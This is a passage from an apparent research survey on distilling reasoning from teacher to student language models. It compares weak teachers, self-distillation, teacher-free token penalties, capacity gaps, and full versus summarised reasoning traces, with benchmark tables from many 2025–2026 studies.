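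These experiments used small models and artificial data, and in the GPT-2 test the teacher and student had the same architecture. The students also received a probability for every class. In the smaller networks, accuracy on unseen examples fell when Behrens and Zdeborová set the lowest probabilities in each label to zero. This suggests that students would learn much less from a list of the few most likely tokens, which is the most that commercial developers have tended to offer. Written answers contain even less information about the teacher's probabilities, so passing on facts this way would take a very large number of samples.

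## Experiments that change the teacher or the student

If a student mostly learns to use abilities it already has, its teacher shouldn't need to know more than the student or even be better at the task. Researchers have tested this by replacing the strong teacher with a weaker one, then with a copy of the student, and finally by removing the teacher. Much of the gain in mathematics remained after each change. Other experiments change the student, because a small model can learn less from traces that help a large model than from simpler ones.

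### Weaker teachers

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as teachers for students with 7 to 32 billion. Other researchers had trained the teachers to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, but the students had no such training. Each teacher wrote one solution for each problem in a set of MATH training problems, and the students trained on the correct solutions in five passes. The table gives average scores on four sets of mostly mathematical problems and GPQA. The last column shows the same student's score after reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

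| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | 21.3 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 30.7 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 35.9 | 47.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5B | 30.9 | 38.9 | 50.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7B | 50.5 | 38.9 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

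The paper's headline claim that distillation recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning comes from one student on one test. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 60.2% to 79.0% with distillation from the 1.5B teacher and to 80.2% with reinforcement learning. The paper measures both gains from the teacher's score of 59.0%, which gives 94.3%. Measuring from the student's own starting score gives 94.0%. Averaged over all five tests, this student did slightly better with distillation than with reinforcement learning, while the two larger students, distilled from the same teacher, got just under 60% of the reinforcement learning gain.

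New facts are unlikely to explain the gain, as in Yu and colleagues' experiment with a teacher smaller than its students. But some of the gain probably came from better answer formatting, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 14.1% on GPQA, well below chance.

The teacher's reinforcement learning mattered more than its size. Qwen2.5-32B, which had not had that training, solved 42.5% of the problems in AMC 2023, a mathematics contest, compared with 27.5% for the 1.5B teacher, which had. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.5% after training on all of the 1.5B model's solutions and 40.0%, no higher than before, after training on all of the 32B model's. The test has only 40 problems, but the same ordering held on the other tests in this comparison. The small teacher's solutions apparently helped because of something it had learned in reinforcement learning, such as a more thorough way of working. The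 method therefore still requires reinforcement learning, but on a smaller model.

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on the 1.5B teacher's wrong answers, it averaged 43.8%, and its gain was 65% of the gain from training on correct ones. The larger students, which had larger teachers, kept a little over 80% of the gain. Yu and colleagues' students kept more than Lippmann and Yang's, but in both experiments wrong answers did the most harm to smaller students.

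### A copy of the student as teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that also reads something the student can't see, usually a reference solution to the problem. The training is on-policy, so the copy scores what the student writes. Both models have stored the same facts and skills, so one might assume that the student improves by absorbing the solution's content.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption by giving the teacher a solution to a different problem. The prompt stated that this was neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. The students were Qwen3 models, which can write a long trace before answering (thinking mode) or answer more directly. The table shows average scores on three contests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament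 (HMMT).

| Student | Before training | Teacher saw the right solution | Teacher saw another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

The smallest model probably starts highest because its test allowed thinking mode. For all three students, an unrelated solution worked at least as well as the right one, so the students can't have needed the answer to the given problem or the method for solving it.

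Ichihara and colleagues then varied what the teacher of Qwen3-4B saw.

| Text shown to the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 18.7 |
| The problem alone | 0.8 |
| The right final answer | 15.3 |
| The right solution | 23.1 |
| Solutions to various other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| One algebra solution, the same throughout | 28.5 |
| That solution with an error and a wrong answer | 29.6 |
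| That solution at more than three times the length | 26.0 |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

Showing the teacher the same algebra solution throughout training worked better than showing it the correct solution to each problem, and adding an error to that solution did no harm. A 204-token solution to one problem could hardly have supplied the facts needed for competition mathematics. It more likely changed how the teacher wrote, and the student picked up the change.

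But the teacher couldn't use just any text. After training with the 1 + 1 example, the student's answers averaged about 19,000 tokens, three times as many as with the algebra solution. With physics solutions, many answers got stuck in repetition. These students may have failed mainly because they didn't finish their answers. The drop to 0.8 when the teacher was given only the problem is odd, because a copy of the student with no extra information should make nearly the same predictions and so change the student very little. This kind of training is evidently fragile. Ichihara and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences in the table may not be real.

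*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared complete solutions with more abstract hints, such as the name of a strategy or the category of the problem. The best choice depended on the student's size and the task, so more information wasn't always better, even when it was relevant.

### Thinking mode

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the gain from self-distillation to the teacher's thinking mode. An earlier study had reported that self-distillation with reference solutions improved mathematical reasoning, but its student wrote answers with thinking mode off, while its teacher scored them with thinking mode on. The teacher therefore had two advantages, the reference solutions and thinking mode, and Adhinarta and colleagues varied them separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score on the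 same three contests with thinking mode off, which was 19.3% before training.

| Text shown to the teacher | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the teacher's thinking mode, and showing the teacher the correct solution added nothing. With a thinking teacher, the student did best when the teacher saw no solution, possibly because a finished solution makes the teacher's predictions more confident. Adhinarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which teachers that saw the solution seldom used words such as "wait" and "perhaps", and their students became worse at correcting themselves.

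The students' answers support this explanation. Across the Qwen3 models, training with a thinking teacher made answers 2.7 to 5.8 times longer. Many included the marker that ends a block of thinking, although the prompt had already closed that block. The students had learned to think even when thinking mode was supposed to be off. With thinking mode on, the untrained model already scored 63.1%, far above every score in the table, and self-distillation raised this by only about two points.

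Both groups found that the right solution was unnecessary, but their results differ on whether a teacher without thinking mode helps. Ichihara and colleagues found that such a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's score by 11 points with the right solution and 21 with an unrelated one, while Adhinarta and colleagues found that it hardly changed the score. Both used mathematics problems from the same collection. The prompts may explain the difference, given how much the choice of text mattered for Qwen3-4B. Adhinarta and colleagues averaged over four random seeds, so their result is probably more reliable.

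They also tested a related method in which the teacher sees one of the student's own successful answers, plus any error messages. Earlier results on programming looked good, but those researchers had trained and tested the student on the same problems. When Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two, Qwen3-8B improved by 23.1 points on the training problems but got 2.5 points worse on new ones. Reinforcement learning improved its score on new problems by 3.7 points.

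Similarly, self-distillation on multiple-choice chemistry questions raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its average on biology, materials science, physics and tool use by 16.6 points. If the model had learned a reusable way of reasoning, its other scores should not have fallen. This is evidence against the first part of the claim, though only for this method. A student can also answer multiple-choice questions without much reasoning, so training on them may have done little to encourage it.

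### No teacher at all

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, went further and removed the teacher. In the version of on-policy distillation they studied, each token the student generates gets a score of log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

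Ding and Zhang first checked these scores on the tokens of the final answer, where the sign should clearly be positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. The student was Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. A 4-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to 20.4% of correct answers and positive scores to 40.8% of wrong ones. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to about 97% of both, so its scores were almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Ding and Zhang suggest that the student's solutions were too unlike what the larger teacher would write.

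Training only on solutions with misleading scores worked about as well as training on the others. However, the final answer is only a few tokens long, and the teacher's scores for the rest of the solution may have been more useful.

Ding and Zhang then gave a fixed score of −0.5 to the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability under the student and ignored the rest. This improved the student about as much as the 4-billion-parameter teacher did. A fixed positive score instead made the student's output degenerate into garbled text.

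Penalising unlikely tokens can help because the probability they lose moves to other tokens. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and writes the third. With a score of −0.5, the formula lowers that token's logit in proportion to 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. It raises the other two in proportion to 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.195. The student becomes less likely to write a token to which it had given a low probability. Penalising the second token instead would move probability mainly to the first, and penalising the first would move it mainly to the second, so several good options can remain likely.

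The final version of the method uses a larger penalty where the student's entropy is high. The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's averages on the same three contests.

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | One attempt | Within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, no further training | 9.6 | 31.1 |
| Thinking off, distilled from Qwen3-4B | 22.2 | 54.4 |
| Thinking off, reinforcement learning | 24.8 | 54.4 |
| Thinking off, penalty without a teacher | 35.8 | 65.6 |
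| Thinking on, no further training | 35.2 | 71.1 |

The last row shows where the gain probably came from. With no teacher and no correct answers to learn from, the model did about as well as it already could with thinking mode on. Its answers also became much longer and included words such as "wait" and "but" more often. When Ding and Zhang exempted the positions where such words were among the likely options, most of the improvement disappeared.

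The second column shows that the share of problems solved within 32 attempts more than doubled without any outside source of knowledge. In the disputes over pass@k, a similar rise after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the teacher supplied anything new, at least when the student has a thinking mode it isn't using.

Gains were smaller for models that were already strong without the penalty. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B gained 35.4 points, Qwen3.5-9B gained 11.5, and Olmo3-7B-Instruct gained 7.4. The version of Olmo 3 trained to think at length gained 5.4.

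### Transfer or recovery

"Transfer" is a misleading word for gains like these because it suggests that the student received something it lacked. The Qwen3 models could already reason at length before this training, which got them to do so without being prompted. Part of the apparent transfer is therefore existing ability made more reliable. This fits the second part of the claim, that students gain few facts, but it weakens the explanation in the third, because a model with a thinking mode has already been trained on plenty of written-out reasoning.

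The experiments don't show that teachers are unnecessary in general. Ichihara and colleagues mention that Qwen3's developers trained the smaller models by distillation from stronger ones, so Ding and Zhang may have brought out a way of reasoning that a teacher had supplied earlier. A penalty on unlikely tokens also contains no information about the entries in Tang and Yang's random tables, so it could not teach a model those entries. A better test would apply the penalty to a model never trained on reasoning traces.

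### When simpler traces work better

A very small model has less ability to draw on than the students above, and may gain little from a strong teacher's reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to MATH problems from different teachers. One comparison used long traces full of reflection from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other used solutions from Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests for eight of the students.

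| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
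| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All the students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and all the larger ones did better with long traces. The smaller teacher was better only for students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

One comparison suggests that facts play a part. Training on long traces hurt Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B much less than Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of the same size that has had much less training on mathematics. Li, Yue and colleagues conjecture that small students fail to learn the reasoning because they lack knowledge of the subject. If they are right, reasoning does build on facts from pretraining, as the third part of the claim says, but we can't assume that every student has those facts. But the mathematical model had also seen more worked solutions, so familiarity with the reasoning could explain the result just as well.

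To remedy this, Li, Yue and colleagues mixed long and short traces in a one-to-four ratio, or mixed solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long traces only | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Short traces only | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Long and short mixed | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| Large teacher only | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Small teacher only | 39.4 | 31.2 |
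| Large and small mixed | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Each mixture outperformed both of its components, but some of these differences come from very few problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 2.5 points higher with mixed traces than with short ones, and 1.5 of those points come from three more correct answers on a 40-question test.

### The capacity gap re-examined

The capacity gap is the idea that a student can be too weak to learn from a strong teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Li, Yue and colleagues' data and code, and added the students' scores before distillation, which the original study had left out. Most of the students had got worse, so the original tables largely show which traces did the least harm. Small students might have scored better with short traces only because those traces harmed them less.

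Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a flaw in the test of mixed data. The original code processed 20 examples per update for the mixtures but only 2 for ordinary distillation, so students trained on a mixture went through a tenth as many updates. When they used batches of 20 for everything, Qwen2.5-7B did at least as well on MATH problems after training on the large teacher's solutions alone as it did after training on the mixture. The mixture's benefit may therefore have come mostly from fewer updates, though they didn't report this check for the 3-billion-parameter students.

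To find tasks where distillation might help, they selected the 15 BigBench Hard tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by the widest margins, more than 30 points on average. They also let each teacher contribute every example it had solved. The original study had kept only the examples that both teachers solved, which removed one of a strong teacher's main advantages.

Distillation now improved the students consistently on 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, and on 10 when they differed in trace length. The weaker teacher was better for the smallest students, a sign of a capacity gap, on 8 of the 11 tasks but only 2 of the 10. So the gap does exist on some tasks, but long traces seem to cause less trouble than the results on MATH suggested. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single run.

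When one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did as well or better at every size. Most of this advantage came from having more training examples. On a bracket-completion task, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 training examples and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both sets of students trained on the 44 examples that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points, so the stronger teacher's explanations were apparently not much better than the weaker teacher's.

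Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from covering more problems. But even their smallest set had 500 problems, while a typical BigBench Hard task supplied fewer than 150 examples, so the students here may not have had enough to learn from.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also tested teachers and students from different model families, training Qwen2.5 students on solutions by Google's Gemma 2 models for five tasks selected in the same way. Distillation helped on all five, and only one showed signs of a capacity gap.

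### Continuing a teacher's solution

Model size only roughly predicts whether a student can use a particular trace. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly before any distillation. The student saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and tried to finish it four times from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of these 12 attempts that reach the right answer.

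In the methane example, a student that sees only the first quarter would know to convert grams to moles, but would still have to supply the equation and the atomic masses. After three quarters, it would have little left to do but multiply 0.5 by 44. A student that succeeds only after seeing three quarters can do the arithmetic but not the earlier steps.

Li, Guo and colleagues used 1,000 solutions and three Qwen3 students. They split the solutions equally into "robust" and "fragile" groups, based on how well the smallest student handled them.

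| Student | All solutions | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0 | 94.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9 | 99.1 | 84.8 |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters recovered 85.5% overall. For the smallest student, the gap between the two groups was 65.7 points when the student saw a quarter of the solution and 23.4 points when it saw three quarters. It therefore struggled mostly with the middle of the solutions, not the last calculation. The gap narrowed in larger students, but this is less informative than it looks because the researchers chose the fragile group specifically for being hard for the smallest student.

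They also distilled each student from the next larger Qwen3 model, using the teacher's full probabilities and reverse KL. The students trained on easier mathematics and programming problems than those in the tests.

| Student | Teacher | Competition mathematics, before → after | Programming, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 21.2 → 25.5 | 33.5 → 37.2 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 36.8 → 39.4 | 57.9 → 60.4 |
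| 4B | 8B | 48.0 → 48.0 | 73.8 → 75.6 |
| 8B | 14B | 49.9 → 48.9 | 82.9 → 83.5 |

Here the smallest student gained the most, whereas in Li, Yue and colleagues' experiments small students did worst with strong teachers' traces. Its teacher was only one size larger, and the full probabilities showed it which alternatives were also reasonable. Li, Guo and colleagues argue that this information matters most where a student can't easily continue the written solution. In a separate test, switching from written text to full probabilities raised scores by 15.8 points for students trained on fragile solutions and by 8.8 points for those trained on robust ones.

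The evidence for a cut-off at about 2 billion parameters is weaker. The two smaller students had all their parameters trained, but the two larger ones were trained with LoRA, so the training method could explain why the larger ones gained so little. The programming gains are also small in absolute terms, ranging from six more problems solved out of 164 for the smallest student to one more for the largest.

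Prefix recovery can't show why a student fails. In the methane example, a student that fails after the first quarter may not have learned the atomic masses, or it may have learned them but fail to identify that the problem requires them. Supplying only the missing facts, as Kang and colleagues did with retrieved passages, and measuring recovery again would help distinguish these causes.

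## Comparisons of full reasoning, summaries and actions alone

Direct comparisons mostly favour full reasoning, but on long tasks in which a model acts step by step, short summaries have taught students at least as much. If a student learns reasoning patterns from its teacher's written steps, it should learn less from shorter steps and least from results alone. That would also limit what it can learn from closed models, which show at most a summary of their reasoning.

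### Exact traces and summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes how the company tries to stop others from extracting its models' capabilities through distillation. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises a comparison from it. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, using either the teacher's exact reasoning traces or high-level summaries. After supervised fine-tuning and some light reinforcement learning, the students trained on exact traces did better.

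The first part of the claim predicts this result. The advantage also lasted through reinforcement learning, even though that training gives a student a chance to learn what the summaries left out. But O'Shei's account gives no scores, model sizes or numbers of examples, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI has an interest in the result, because it uses the finding to justify hiding its models' reasoning. O'Shei doesn't dispute the finding but opposes the policy, arguing that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

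### What compression costs

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large open models, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each write about 280,000 correct reasoning traces. More than 60% of the questions were medical, and about a third were mathematical. Two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, then rewrote the traces to 9–21% of their original length, with instructions to keep the essential steps.

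The table shows the students' overall accuracy with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher. For the "cut off" column, the researchers cut each original trace to the length of Ministral's version and kept the final answer. The first three students were trained with LoRA, and the last had all its parameters trained.

| Student | Full traces | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral | Cut off | Answers alone |
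|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 76.9 | – |

Full traces gave the best overall accuracy for every student, with both teachers and both training methods. This included the smallest student, although Li, Yue and colleagues had found that very small students learn more from short traces.

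Students trained on compressed traces reached up to 96% of the accuracy of those trained on full traces, with 12–30% as many training tokens. The 96% figure overstates how well compression preserves the benefit of full traces, because it includes questions a student could have answered without training on any reasoning. The compressed traces in the table kept between 42% and 84% of the advantage that full traces had over answers alone.

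The results also vary by subject, as the next table shows for Qwen3.5-9B, again trained with LoRA. The last column covers common-sense and reading tests unlike anything in the training data.

| Training text | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Unfamiliar reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 94.3 | 94.5 | 75.5 | 92.2 |
| Compressed by Llama | 90.4 | 92.8 | 71.5 | 86.9 |
| Compressed by Ministral | 88.9 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
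| Cut off | 61.2 | 93.8 | 71.8 | 82.8 |
| Answers alone | 31.9 | 91.1 | 65.3 | 76.5 |

In mathematics, a short but complete derivation was almost as good as the full trace, while only the beginning of a long derivation was far worse. This fits the large losses that Li, Cao and colleagues found when they deleted steps. In science and medicine, truncating a trace did no more harm than rewriting it.

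Griot and colleagues attribute the losses in medicine to missing facts, since medical traces are full of drug names and doses that a shorter version has to leave out. If they are right, students do learn some facts from full traces, contrary to the second part of the claim. But this student lost about as much on the unfamiliar reasoning tests (just over 5 points with either compressor) as in medicine (4 to 6 points). Drug names can hardly matter on those reasoning tests, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. Mistakes by the compressing models probably contributed little, since gpt-oss-120B rated 98% of the compressed traces faithful to the originals.

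The students trained on full traces also trained on more tokens. Each student made one pass over its data, which for Qwen3.5-9B was 635 million tokens of full traces but only 102 million or 74 million tokens of compressed ones. More passes over the compressed traces might have narrowed the gap.

Models trained on full traces also wrote more during the tests. Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning had a median length of 4,219 characters after training on full traces, and 1,004 or 700 after training on compressed ones. The extra computation could have raised its scores even if the model had not learned to reason better.

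Longer answers can also lower a student's score. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.8% after training on full traces and 58.1% after training on shorter versions written by Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and the student trained on full traces hit the cap on 15.4% of all its test questions. When the teacher was gpt-oss-120B, which is less wordy, the student hit the cap less often, and full traces again gave the higher score, 69.0% to 63.2%.

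### Learning from a teacher's actions

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) varied the training text but did not control how the students reasoned in the tests. Every student wrote its own reasoning before each action, even if it had trained on none of the teacher's reasoning. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters that had already learned to reason at length.

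Both tests used long tasks. In AppWorld, a model writes code to operate everyday apps, for example to count the friends someone has added on a payment app since March. In SWE-bench Verified, it fixes reported problems in real software projects. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, worked through separate training tasks, and the students trained on its actions with its full reasoning, a summary of at most two sentences per step, or no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

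| Training text | AppWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 32B | SWE-bench, 4B | SWE-bench, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Actions alone | 17.9 | 25.4 | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Actions and full reasoning | 29.2 | 27.8 | 3.9 | 21.1 |
| Actions and summaries | 34.5 | 29.8 | 15.1 | 21.7 |

Training on actions alone at least doubled the success rate in all four cases, so these students did not need to see the teacher's reasoning to improve. Full reasoning was still significantly better than actions alone for the smaller student on AppWorld and the larger one on SWE-bench.

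Summaries had the highest average in every column, but their lead over full reasoning was statistically significant only for the smaller student on SWE-bench. The results are stronger evidence that summaries can match full reasoning than that they can beat it.

The content of the summaries mattered. When Kopiczko and colleagues shuffled them so that each described a different step, the smaller student scored 23.0% on AppWorld and 3.7% on SWE-bench. They also had a model explain each action afterwards without seeing the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on these explanations reached 29.0% on AppWorld, achieving about two-thirds of the gain that real summaries added to actions alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from attaching a sensible reason to each action, whether or not it was the teacher's.

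The students may also have learned facts from the actions, such as which functions an app offers and what inputs they take. Such facts are less likely to explain the gains on SWE-bench, because the researchers excluded the test's software projects from the training data.

The student learned more from a stronger teacher's actions alone than from a weaker teacher's actions and full reasoning together. The stronger teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, is a closed OpenAI model whose full reasoning is hidden. It completes 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks, compared with 60.7% for the weaker teacher, Qwen3.6-27B. Trained on Luna's actions alone, the smaller student reached 35.1%. With the reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides, it reached 48.2%. But when the researchers left out the summaries and kept the other visible text that Luna wrote around its actions, the student's score dropped to 5.6%, lower than before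 training, so more visible text is evidently not always better.

### Replacing the student's reasoning or adding to it

A further test by Kopiczko and colleagues helps reconcile these results. They put the same summaries where the teacher's full reasoning would normally go, so the student learned to write them as its own reasoning. The smaller student then scored 23.4% on AppWorld, compared with 29.2% for full reasoning and 34.5% when the summaries were outside the reasoning. With Luna's summaries, the score fell from 48.2% to 33.9%.

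Summaries were thus worse than full reasoning when they replaced it, as in *Compress-Distill*, where students also learned to reason in the compressed style. That may be why even gpt-oss-20B, which could already reason at length, lost about 5 points there. When summaries accompany an action instead, the student largely keeps its own way of reasoning.

Before training, 98% of the smaller student's reasoning passages at the start of AppWorld tasks contained the word "Wait". Training on the teacher's full reasoning reduced this to 5%, close to the teacher's own 9%, while training on summaries reduced it to 77% and training on actions alone to 90%. Full reasoning changed the way the student reasoned more than summaries or actions did, but it did not give the best results.

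The student still needed its own reasoning. On SWE-bench, the larger student trained on summaries completed 21.7% of the tasks when it could reason first and 5.1% when it could not. It had learned from the teacher what to do at each point, but it could only apply this by reasoning, mostly in ways it already knew.

Knowing what to do next, such as reading an app's documentation before calling its functions, counts as a reasoning pattern because it is reusable. A student can learn it from actions because a list of actions shows every decision the teacher made, whereas the final answer to a mathematics problem shows almost none. "Actions alone" in an agent's task are therefore more like a compressed trace than a bare answer, and the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

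The type of task doesn't explain everything. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained students to carry out tasks on websites, and removing the teacher's reasoning lowered their success rate from 41.5% to 33.6%. Keeping the reasoning but cutting each passage off after 500 or 250 characters was worse than removing it, with success rates of 31.0% and 26.8%. Llama-3.1-8B had also done worse with traces that broke off than with answers alone, perhaps because a student trained on unfinished reasoning learns to leave its own unfinished.

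In the same study, a teacher with a larger thinking budget produced a much weaker student, which scored 24.4%. The researchers suspect that more of this teacher's reasoning was hidden and that its written traces were only a condensed version. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025), by contrast, found no consistent difference between detailed, minimal and summarised traces, and suggests that extra detail may not help once a student has a minimum amount of reasoning to learn from.

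OpenAI's result is the hardest to explain. Coding and security work also consist largely of actions, so one would expect summaries to do well if only the type of task mattered. Summaries may have done worse because the students learned to write them in place of full reasoning, or because the students could not reason well to begin with. O'Shei does not say whether either was the case.

How much a student can learn from a chat model's visible replies depends heavily on the subject. A typical reply to a mathematics question includes a short worked solution, which resembles a compressed trace and could teach a student most of what the full trace would. But Li, Cao and colleagues' student got worse after training on finished solutions with the thinking removed. That student already solved many of the problems before training, whereas two of the students in *Compress-Distill* started from Qwen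 base models and may have had more to gain from any worked solution.

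## Analyses of what trained students write and where the change lies

Test scores don't show some of the changes distillation makes in a student, such as how often Kopiczko and colleagues' student wrote "Wait". Other researchers have mainly studied the text the student writes or its parameters. They found that students learn new habits and use old ones more often, and that some pick up tendencies unrelated to the task.

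### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the student

A student might imitate its teacher on the training problems but go back to its old way of writing on new ones. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to check this by comparing the teacher, the original student and the distilled student.

Liu and colleagues first had the distilled model answer problems it had not trained on, 16 times for each 2024 AIME problem and 8 times for each GPQA problem. They split the answers into sentences, gave each answer to all three models, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every token given the text before it. This step takes little compute because none of the models has to generate new text.

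The probability of a sentence with n tokens is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging this way allows comparison even when the models split text into different tokens. Suppose the distilled model writes "Let me check." partway through a problem. The probabilities might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | "Let" | "me" | "check" | "." | Whole sentence |
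|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Original student | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Distilled model | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues then apply four rules in order.

1. If all three probabilities lie within 0.1 of one another, the sentence is shared.
2. Otherwise, if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than a threshold (0.1 to 0.2, depending on the model and test), the sentence is teacher-originated.
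3. If the original student's probability exceeds the teacher's by more than the threshold, the sentence is student-originated.
4. Any remaining sentence is boosted. The teacher and the original student roughly agree on it, but the distilled model gives it a different probability, usually a higher one.

In the example, the teacher's probability is 0.35 above the original student's, so the sentence is classed as teacher-originated. If the original student had given it 0.55, it would be classed as boosted. If the distilled model had also given it only 0.60, it would be classed as shared.

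Liu and colleagues point out that a teacher-originated sentence need not be new to the student. The original student could already check its work, but it would have written "Let me check." only about once in every 220 times it reached this point, because the probabilities it gave the four tokens multiply to 0.0045.

The rules can also miss real differences. If two models give a 20-token sentence average probabilities of 0.80 and 0.88, the gap is under 0.1, yet the second model is almost seven times as likely to write the whole sentence. Some sentences would also count as boosted even if training had changed the student at random, because text sampled from the distilled model tends to contain sentences to which that model assigns high probability.

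To check the method, Liu and colleagues replaced the real teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with gpt-oss-120B, which was not used in the training. The share of sentences labeled teacher-originated fell and the share labeled student-originated rose, so the labels reflect something specific to the real teacher.

### New sentences and boosted ones

Liu and colleagues applied the method to three public models: DeepSeek's students with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and LIMO-v2, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter LIMO model. In all three, teacher-originated and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average, so the students did not go back to their old way of writing on new problems.

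Teacher-originated sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the distilled models analysed the question and planned what to do. This is partly due to the special token that opens a block of thinking, which the original students could not use properly. The two kinds of sentence had different relationships with correct answers.

| Distilled model | Teacher-originated sentences more common in | Boosted sentences more common in |
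|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 7B student | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| DeepSeek's 8B student | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| LIMO-v2 (32B) | Correct answers, early on | Correct answers, later on |

Liu and colleagues conclude that distillation often activates patterns a student already has, but not all of these patterns are worth activating in a small model. But the model's size may not be the reason, because LIMO-v2 was trained on only about a thousandth as many examples as DeepSeek's 7B student. The comparison also pools easy and hard questions, unlike Feng and colleagues' study of dead ends, so a type of sentence could be more common in wrong answers just because hard questions call for it.

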